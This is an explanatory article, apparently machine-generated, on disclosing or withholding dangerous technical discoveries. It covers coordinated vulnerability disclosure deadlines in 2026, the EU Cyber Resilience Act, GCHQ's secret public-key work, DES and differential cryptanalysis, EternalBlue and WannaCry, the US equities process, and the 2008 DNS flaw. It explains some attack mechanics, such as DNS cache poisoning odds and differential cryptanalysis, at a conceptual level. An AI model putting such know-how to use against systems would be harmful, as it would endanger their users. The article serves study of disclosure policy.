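# Disclosing or suppressing dangerous technical discoveries: coordinated disclosure and staged release of AI capabilities

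## The choice a discoverer faces, and the rules for reporting flaws

A dangerous technical discovery lets whoever has it break a technology that other people depend on. It may be a mistake in a web server's code, a weakness in a protocol that every network uses, or a shortcut through the mathematics behind an encryption scheme. More recently, it may be an AI model that can find many such weaknesses. Maintainers need the facts to repair the technology, and attackers need much the same facts to break in. The discoverer therefore has to decide who should learn of the discovery and when, usually without knowing whether someone else has already made it.

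A discoverer has five options. The first is to delete the result, destroying the notes and code so that nobody, including the discoverer, can use or leak them. The second is to keep the record secret within a small circle, either out of caution or to use the method. Both are forms of suppression, because nobody who could make a repair learns of the problem. The third is for a research group to drop a line of work before it produces a result, or before it produces another. The fourth is to disclose in stages, telling those who can make the repair first and everyone else later. The equivalent for an AI model is staged release, in which the developer gives more people access to the model, or makes more of its abilities available, at each step. The fifth is to publish everything at once, so that defenders and attackers get the information at the same time. The merits of each option depend largely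 on how long a repair takes and on the chance of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

### Three kinds of discovery

Most discoveries are bugs in a single product, which its maker can fix with an update, but repair times vary widely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, keeps a public log of its reports. According to its *Reporting Transparency* page, in 2026 the volunteers behind the FreeType font library fixed three flaws within a day of hearing about them, and Microsoft fixed one in Windows in eight days. Imagination, which makes graphics processors, took between 84 and 101 days to fix each of four others.

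No single maker can correct a flaw in a shared design. Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in the way modern processors run instructions ahead of time, affected chips from several manufacturers, and the repairs involved operating systems and compilers as well as the chips. Project Zero normally published after 90 days but waited 216 for these two (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the mathematical assumption behind an encryption scheme fails, no patch may be possible. Standards bodies then have to agree on a replacement, and everyone who used the old scheme has to move to it, which takes years.

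A model that can find many flaws is a capability rather than a single fact. Even if its developer reports every flaw the model has found so far and vendors patch them all, the model will find more, and another developer's model that is as good can find them too. The developer can control who may use its model and which abilities are switched on. Tiered access means giving different users different capabilities of one model, according to who they are and what the developer has checked them for.

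### How coordinated disclosure works

The software industry developed its reporting rules for ordinary bugs. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can repair it, and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how a vendor should receive reports and how it should tell the public about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111, now in its second edition (IEC, 2019), covers the steps in between. Both remain current, though ISO has marked the first for revision and has a working draft to replace the second. Neither is binding by itself, and 29147 is for vendors who choose to practise disclosure.

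A finder works out how to make a program misbehave, writes down the steps that reproduce the fault, and sends them privately to the vendor. During triage, the vendor's engineers repeat the steps, confirm that the flaw is real, and judge how much harm it could do, which determines how soon they deal with it. They then write and test a fix. Throughout this process, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period called an embargo. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day.

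Before publication, the flaw receives a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that users and vendors can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many large vendors are authorized to assign these numbers for their own products. The vendor also drafts an advisory, a notice describing the flaw and how to get the patch or, if there is none, how to reduce the risk. The vendor and the finder publish on the agreed day, and the entry is added to the CVE list and then to the United States' National Vulnerability Database. Full technical details sometimes follow weeks later.

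Publication does not protect anyone who has not installed the fix. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* therefore treats promoting deployment as a separate phase. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an earlier delay, which he named the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker may have fixed its driver, but the phone company that uses the chip has not yet included the fix in an update customers can download.

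Such chains of suppliers are the main reason for having a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. A finder who cannot reach a vendor, or who faces dozens of them, can hand the case over. As CERT/CC describes its procedure, the staff first check the report and decide whether to take it on; they may decline even a valid one, for lack of time or because the flaw is minor. They contact the vendor, set an embargo, help to develop and test patches, and trace the downstream vendors who build the flawed component into their own products. Where possible, they give those vendors the patch privately before publication. A week or two before publishing, they send the draft notice to the vendor and the finder for comment. If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn the downstream vendors, and then publishes anyway. The finder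 does not control CERT/CC's timetable but remains free to publish alone at any time.

Experienced organizations disagree about how many people to tell early. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows staff to inform anyone they trust who can contribute to the solution, including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected and operators of critical infrastructure that staff believe to be at risk. Google Project Zero refuses requests for early sharing by default, because its researchers had seen embargoed sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, with no consistent rule about who was included. The two positions reflect different work, since a coordinator for many vendors has to inform many people to do its job, while a team that reports a bug to one company usually does not.

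### Why there are deadlines

Vendors once left reports of flaws unanswered. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let the vendor decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A vendor who believes that only the finder knows of a flaw has little reason to hurry, but attackers often found the same flaws. CERT/CC had seen frustrated finders publish everything to force vendors to act. In a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October that year it would disclose every reported flaw 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch.

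The 45-day rule still stands. CERT/CC thinks that deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and sees no gain in a shorter one. It publishes sooner when attackers are using the flaw, and later when the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline for vendors to patch flaws. By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 flaws under that deadline and had published 95 of them before users could get a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures and there is no control group, but the contrast with the preceding decade is large.

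Google Project Zero argues that publishing a flaw that has no fix is mostly not reckless. A typical report describes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in, so a handful of unfixed disclosures barely changes what attackers can do, while the threat of disclosure speeds up every other repair. The argument assumes that turning a report into a working attack takes a lot of labour and that missed deadlines are rare.

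AI has weakened the first premise. In May 2026 The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, compared the code of the web framework React before and after a security fix and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit in half an hour. Skilled people used to need days. Anand also reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the preceding six weeks. Embargoes have become fragile for the same reason. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw known as "Dirty Frag" secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. These few episodes are weak evidence about the average bug, but the organisations that report flaws in bulk describe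 the same trend.

### The deadlines in late 2026

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90 plus 30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to ship a fix. If a vendor met that deadline, the team withheld the details for 30 days after the fix so that users could install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published the details on day 90, or allowed up to 14 more days if a patch was about to appear. In July 2025 the team also began to list publicly, within about a week of each report, the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, without technical details. Willis hoped that a phone maker who saw a chip supplier's name on the list would start asking for the fix.

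Project Zero abandoned the 90-plus-30 rule in a post on 13 November 2026. Its new policy, "Full X", sets a single deadline, under which the team publishes X days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists three reasons for the change. Language models help attackers find and exploit the same bugs during the embargo. They also analyze patches so quickly that withholding the details for another month gives users false comfort. And the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one. The team will still make rare exceptions for hardware.

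Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for disclosing flaws that its models find in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company's earlier policy assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaws, and it no longer believes either. It will still wait after a patch before publishing the full details, but for 30 days instead of 45. OpenAI had started from a similar expectation but left its timelines open-ended. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it explained that it expected models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers would need longer to resolve.

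| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication, late 2026 | Announced change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | CERT/CC |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, fixed or not | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Help Net Security |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | Infosecurity Magazine |
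| OpenAI | No fixed limit (policy of June 2025) | None | OpenAI |

The deadline is shorter for flaws that attackers are already using. Google allows seven days, because more devices are compromised each day a flaw stays undisclosed, and Anthropic has the same limit.

The two new policies treat severity differently. Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero argues, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a bug. Severity does affect the damage if they find it. A serious flaw therefore makes both silence and publication without a fix more dangerous, so severity alone cannot determine how long a deadline should be.

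It is doubtful that vendors can keep up. On 3 November, Project Zero's log for 2026 showed 57 closed reports. Vendors had closed 19 of them within 30 days, and the median time was 42 days. At that pace, a 30-day rule would have exposed about two thirds of these flaws before they were fixed. The second premise of Project Zero's old argument, that missed deadlines are rare, would then also be false. Vendors did have 90 days, and a shorter deadline is meant to make them work faster. But six more reports had already passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

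Project Zero delayed the change until 2028 because the vendors it consulted feared that a sudden switch would reveal unfixed bugs to attackers and push vendors to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from elsewhere. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that software maintainers would burn out and give up. Their load is growing. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025.

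### What the law requires

All of these deadlines are private policy, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has put some duties into law. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning most software and connected devices on the EU market. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, the same day ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the online platform for the reports (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

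A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which passes them to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. The national team may hold a report back from those counterparts in what ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* call "particularly exceptional circumstances", and ENISA then sees only part of the report. The manufacturer must also inform the users whom the flaw affects. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

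The reporting duty is narrow. The European Union defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The 24-hour deadline does not apply to a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, however dangerous, or to an independent researcher or an AI company that finds a flaw in somebody else's product. ENISA plans to let anyone report flaws voluntarily, but that function is not yet running. From 11 December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to have a policy for coordinated disclosure, to report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it, and to share any fix they have written. Organisations that support open-source projects will come under the reporting duty on the same date.

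The Digital Omnibus, a pending package of amendments, would create a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws but leave the deadlines unchanged. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* page summarises the package as "report once, share many". According to the legislative tracker BILL, the EU institutions were negotiating it on 7 October 2026.

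### Encryption, where a repair can take years

Both CERT/CC and Anthropic allow longer disclosure timetables when a fix requires rewriting a standard. This matters most in encryption, because so many products rely on the same few schemes.

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate in secret. Each user has two keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that only the user can use to unlock it. Digital signatures also use a pair of keys, but the private key signs and the public key checks the signature. It must be infeasible to work out the private key from the public one, so each scheme relies on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. In RSA, which dates from 1977, the public key contains a number n = p × q, where p and q are secret primes. Multiplying them is fast, but n commonly has more than 600 digits,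 and no publicly known method makes it feasible to factor a number that large on ordinary computers. Elliptic-curve schemes use points on a curve. A computer can quickly calculate the point kG from a starting point G and a secret whole number k, but recovering k from G and kG is hard, even with much shorter keys than RSA needs. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer would solve both problems efficiently. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and read it once such a machine exists, so companies and governments are already installing post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Most of the replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical version, the attacker sees a table of numbers A and the result b = As + e, calculated modulo a fixed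 number q, and has to find the secret s without knowing the small random errors e added to the equations. The American standards institute NIST issued its first standards of this kind in August 2024. Nobody has proved that factoring, the elliptic-curve problem or the lattice problem is hard. Confidence in them comes from decades of failed attempts at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and signatures. One successful attempt could force users to adopt longer keys or replace the scheme.

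## Discoveries that governments kept secret, and how long the secrets lasted

Many of the people best able to make or break encryption have worked for governments, which seldom publish what they find. Some of their discoveries have since become public, and enough dates are known to measure how long they stayed secret. An agency may guard a secret long after outsiders have discovered it independently, so the official release date can overstate how long the secret lasted.

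### Public-key encryption, 1970 to 1997

In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to manage vast quantities of key material, because two parties had to share a secret key before they could communicate safely. James Ellis worked for CESG, the branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that protected the government's own communications. Like his colleagues, he assumed that a receiver without a secret key would be no better off than an eavesdropper. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the receiver of a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which nobody else could do. Because the receiver took part in the scrambling, the two ends didn't need a shared key.

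In January 1970 Ellis wrote up a proof that text could work the same way. He imagined three enormous look-up tables, which even an eavesdropper could have. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender uses x and the message to look up the ciphertext in the second table. The receiver uses the ciphertext and k to look up the message in the third. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work back from x to k. Such tables would be far too large to build, so Ellis needed a calculation to replace them.

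Clifford Cocks described a practical method of public-key encryption in a report dated 20 November 1973. The receiver chooses two large primes, P and Q, and sends their product N. The sender raises the message M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. If P = 3 and Q = 11, then N = 33, and a message of 2 becomes 8, because 2³³ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 33. To decipher it, the receiver finds a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Here P′ is 7, and dividing 8⁷ by 11 leaves 2, which is M's remainder on division by 11. A matching calculation gives M's remainder on division by 3, and the two remainders together determine M. An eavesdropper who cannot factor N cannot find P′. RSA is nearly the same, but the sender raises M to a freely chosen power instead of to the power N.

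Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, added a way for two strangers to agree on a key. Both know a base x and a large modulus q, and do all arithmetic modulo q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both get xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. Williamson wrote this up on 10 August 1976, long after he had thought of it.

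By then academics were close to the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in an April 1976 paper, and that November they published the same key-exchange method as Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in a memo dated 4 April 1977. GCHQ had therefore had the general idea to itself for about six years, and a workable cipher for less than three and a half. According to the US Department of Defense, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie later accepted the claim of parallel invention.

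GCHQ kept James Ellis's work on public key cryptography secret until December 1997, twenty years after the RSA memo. Ellis had died a few days before the agency released his account (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). GCHQ did not publish his original 1970 papers until 2016, when its director gave a speech at MIT (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

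Ellis defended the tradition of secrecy. Most scientists gain by publishing first, he wrote, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so agencies release their work only when further secrecy brings no benefit. This argument could justify silence in 1973, but by 1978 anyone could read how RSA worked, and secrecy could at most hide what GCHQ knew and used. Because the discovery was a means of protection and broke nothing, the case is better evidence about rediscovery than about the harm that a secret can prevent. Two small groups working on key distribution reached nearly identical answers within a few years.

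### A repair made in silence

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a payment, and replay it until the machine was empty. Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher for general use. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau called for candidates in May 1973, received nothing suitable, and called again in August 1974. It also asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, to help evaluate the candidates. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977.

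DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. The rest of the cipher is linear and therefore easy to undo, so its strength depends on the numbers in those tables. The bureau published the numbers, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them, and many people suspected that the tables hid a trap door.

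The explanation came from a member of the IBM team, Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. By 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, which it called the "T attack" and which academics later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a few chosen bits, and follows the difference through the cipher instead of the messages themselves. DES mixes in the key with the XOR operation (written ⊕), which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Both messages meet the same key bits k, so the key cancels:

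(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are more likely than others. For one particular input difference in the first S-box, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them results from eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference. The attacker picks a likely chain of differences through all the rounds, then encrypts pairs of messages until one pair ends with the predicted difference and so reveals some bits of the key.

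IBM chose the tables to make such chains improbable. No nonzero input difference could give the same output difference for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that the difference passes through multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by at most a quarter. The team also arranged the connections between rounds so that a difference would spread to at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over a dozen or more rounds, the chance becomes tiny. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated that to attack the full cipher this way, an attacker would have to get the target machine to encipher about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

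After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria for DES secret because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. The secret lasted about fifteen years. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988, the year Biham and Shamir began their work. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without revealing the method. Sean Murphy published the technique in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

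This is the best case for secrecy, because every user of DES received the repair and no attacker learned anything from it. Coppersmith had helped to build the defence and admitted to strong opinions about it, but other evidence supports his account. Outsiders had already inferred several of the criteria from the published tables, and Biham and Shamir had measured the cipher's resistance. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the people who knew of the attack were also designing the cipher and could strengthen it before anyone installed it.

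Designers elsewhere had no published account of the technique to work from. Among them were the designers of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT that Den Boer and Murphy both attacked. IBM's silence, which protected the users of one cipher, left users of others exposed. For as long as the technique stayed secret, the NSA could presumably have used it against FEAL, which was part of its value to the United States.

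### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA had no comparable way to repair Windows quietly. Its program EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on a remote computer without a password. Only Microsoft could fix the flaw, and a fix would have made EternalBlue useless. In May 2017, former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. They said it had produced exceptional intelligence, though some officials had argued early on that the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

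The secret ended after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between machines, locked their files and demanded a ransom. The American government later blamed North Korea.

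WannaCry badly disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) in England, though the attackers were not targeting hospitals in particular. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted mostly by their own precautions, such as shutting down email because central advice had not reached them in time, and some staff went back to pen and paper. WannaCry also hit 595 general practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage stopped growing that evening, when a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" in the program.

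Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the fix was available but nobody had installed it. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April. But it could not order a trust to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. None of the 88 trusts that NHS Digital inspected before the attack had passed. The National Audit Office noted that properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

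Responsibility is therefore hard to divide. Telling Microsoft in 2012 would not have saved every hospital, since those that ignored a patch for two months might have ignored it for longer. But it would have given them years to install the fix or replace their machines, and the attackers would have had to write their own exploit instead of adapting one that a well-funded agency had built and tested. The NSA's warning helped, because without it no patch would have existed when the Shadow Brokers published the attack, but it came too late for many users to install the patch in time.

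### How the American government decides

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from the Obama administration, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House first published the VEP's charter on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that concern was growing at the time about the government's hoard of exploits, after the government lost hacking tools that others used in large attacks.

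Under the charter, an agency that has found or bought a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which circulates the submission to the other participating agencies. Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: State, Treasury, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, Energy, Defense (including the NSA), Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

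The board weighs four kinds of consideration. The first is defensive and covers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to discover or learn of the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers the effect on the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could apply it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

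Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the government had to protect the flaws it kept as carefully as the armed forces protect conventional weapons (SiliconANGLE (2017)), though the EternalBlue leak had already shown how hard that is. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, welcomed the charter but wanted every flaw to go through the process. The rules for exceptions are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many flaws bypass the process. The charter also allows the government to sign agreements with foreign governments and private suppliers that restrict what it may disclose, which matters because agencies buy some of their exploits.

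The process still rests on executive policy, so a later administration can change it without a vote in Congress. The White House abolished Joyce's post in 2018, though the charter lets an equivalent official take over as chair. The charter calls for an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and a 2019 law requires the intelligence agencies to report figures to Congress. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to that year's report, which became public in early 2025. The board had considered ten of them in earlier years, so the government had apparently kept some flaws secret for a time before disclosing them. The report did not include the number the government was still keeping secret, so nobody outside can calculate what share it discloses.

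### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The board needs an estimate of the rate of rediscovery to judge how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Two research groups published estimates in 2017, and their figures for the first 90 days differed at least tenfold.

The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used rare data from a private group of exploit developers, which it called "BUSBY". The group shared information on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 (the count is from Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*). More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart applied survival analysis to 127 exploits with usable dates. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. An exploit "died" when its flaw became public or, as The Intercept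 (2017) explained, when a software upgrade made it useless.

The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long its exploit would last, so an agency could not reliably tell in advance which ones would be long-lived. In a typical stock, other people had found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after one year, and 40% over the full fourteen years (CyberScoop).

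*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used public records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two independent parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had been rediscovered, with rates ranging from 3.5% in OpenSSL to 21.9% in Android.

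| Data | Flaws or exploits | Found again within a month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | 207 | Not given | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 1,798 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 352 | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The Harvard figures come from the October 2017 revision of a paper first released that July. In the first version, Herr and colleagues estimated that rediscovery of flaws held by the American government might account for up to a third of the zero-days that attackers were found using each year. Readers then pointed out problems with the data, such as Chrome "duplicates" that came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. The revision lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points and dropped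 the estimate about government stocks, because nobody outside the government knows what those stocks contain.

Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in the flaws being counted. BUSBY's developers wanted exploits that would work reliably and stay secret, while the public records include any serious flaw that someone reported, often for a reward. According to Threatpost, RAND attributed its low rate to private developers and public bug hunters looking for different kinds of flaw. If one reward-seeker finds a bug in Chrome, another is likely to find it too, but perhaps nobody else will find an obscure weakness that took an expert months to discover.

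The two groups also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and secretly used it, they would still have counted the exploit as alive. Lawfare pointed out that this is the event that worries critics of government secrecy. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it came between the first report and the public fix, because hardly anyone reports a bug that the vendor has already announced. That period can be as short as a week in open-source projects, and the records were incomplete. Two teams found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

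RAND's sample is probably closer to an intelligence agency's stock, which makes its 5.7% rate a better first guess for a flaw that experts selected for long use. For an ordinary serious bug in popular software, the Harvard rates fit better. Android had 287 recorded flaws of high or critical severity in 2016, and Herr and colleagues calculated that someone else would have found about 17 of them at a rate of 6%, but 63 at a rate of 21.9%. Neither rate includes theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. Of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release, only one had previously turned up in other attackers' hands and received a patch, so an agency that relied on rediscovery rates alone would have judged the other four safe.

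Both sets of data also end before AI models could find serious flaws. The rate of rediscovery depends on how many capable people search the same code and how similar their methods are. Herr and colleagues made this point about fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Once a good fuzzer is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it and find the same bugs as defenders. A language model gives the same methods to far more people than a fuzzer does, and users of AI models have since found the same flaws as one another, notably the PHP flaws of October 2026. For flaws that a widely available model can find, the rates measured in 2017 are more likely to be too low than too high.

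## The DNS flaw of 2008: repairing a design that everyone shared

Announcing that a flaw exists, even without details, makes skilled people more likely to rediscover it because they know where to look. Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, took that risk in 2008 after finding a way to corrupt the domain name system (DNS), which nearly everything on the internet depends on. No single company owned the faulty design, so he had to share the secret with many companies to get it repaired.

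### How the attack worked

DNS translates names such as www.example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Most people's computers send these lookups to a resolver, a server that their internet provider usually runs. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers for example.com. It then stores the address those servers return in a cache for a period called the time to live, which may be a day. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false address into the cache and can then send the resolver's users to a fake bank website or divert their email.

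To do this, the attacker has to answer the resolver's question before the genuine server does. Each question carries a 16-bit number, so there are 65,536 possible values, and the resolver ignores any reply with the wrong one. But the attacker can send many forged replies, each with a different guess. With r forgeries in each race and m races, the chance of winning at least once is

1 − (1 − r/65,536)ᵐ

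With 100 forgeries per race, the attacker won about one race in 655. After the attacker lost, the resolver stored the genuine answer and did not ask again until that answer expired. At one race a day, the attacker needed about 450 days for an even chance of winning once.

In *Black Ops 2008*, Kaminsky (2008) explained how to avoid the wait. The attacker makes the resolver look up 1.example.com, then 2.example.com, and so on. The cache has no answer for these names because they do not exist, so each lookup starts a new race immediately. The forged reply refers the resolver to www.example.com, the attacker's real target, and supplies a false address for it. The resolver accepts this address because both names belong to the same domain. Kaminsky's program sent 200 forgeries per name, which gives an even chance of success after about 227 names. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at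 the Heart of the Internet* (2008), some of his test attacks took only ten seconds.

The repair made the attacker guess a second number. A resolver sends each question from a numbered port and accepts the reply only at that port. Many resolvers picked one port when they started and kept it, so an attacker could learn it by making the resolver look up a name in the attacker's own domain. Patched resolvers choose a new port at random for every question. Kaminsky put the number of combinations between 163,840,000 for products that could use 2,500 ports and 2,147,483,648 for those that could use 32,768. At 200 forgeries per name, an attacker would need to try between about 570,000 and 7.4 million names for an even chance of success.

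The flaw remained, because a resolver still accepted any reply with the right two numbers. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) warned that random ports could not completely prevent poisoning. Two days after Kaminsky's public talk that August, a programmer in Moscow reported that two powerful computers on a fast connection could poison a patched server in under ten hours. ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2008) called DNSSEC, a system of digitally signed DNS answers, the only full solution. But DNSSEC protects only domains that have adopted it, and Kaminsky wanted a fix that would protect every domain immediately.

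### From one person to 150 companies

Kaminsky found the flaw by accident early in 2008, while looking for a faster way to deliver video. He contacted Paul Vixie, president of ISC, the non-profit that makes BIND, the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in less than a minute and told Kaminsky never to repeat it over a mobile phone. On 19 March they informed CERT/CC and a few others, according to *Responsible Disclosure*, a case study by CERT's Faber (2008).

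Vixie summoned specialists from several countries to a meeting without telling them why. *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008) describes precautions such as landline calls and spoken codes for authenticating later emails. On 31 March, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters, where Kaminsky showed them an attack that had poisoned a BIND server in under ten seconds. He said he would present the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 6 August, so they had until then to find a fix.

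They agreed to use random ports and to release their patches together on 8 July. If one company had released its patch early, attackers could have studied it and used what they learned against the other companies' customers. The date coincided with Microsoft's monthly patch day and left users about thirty days to install the patches before the talk.

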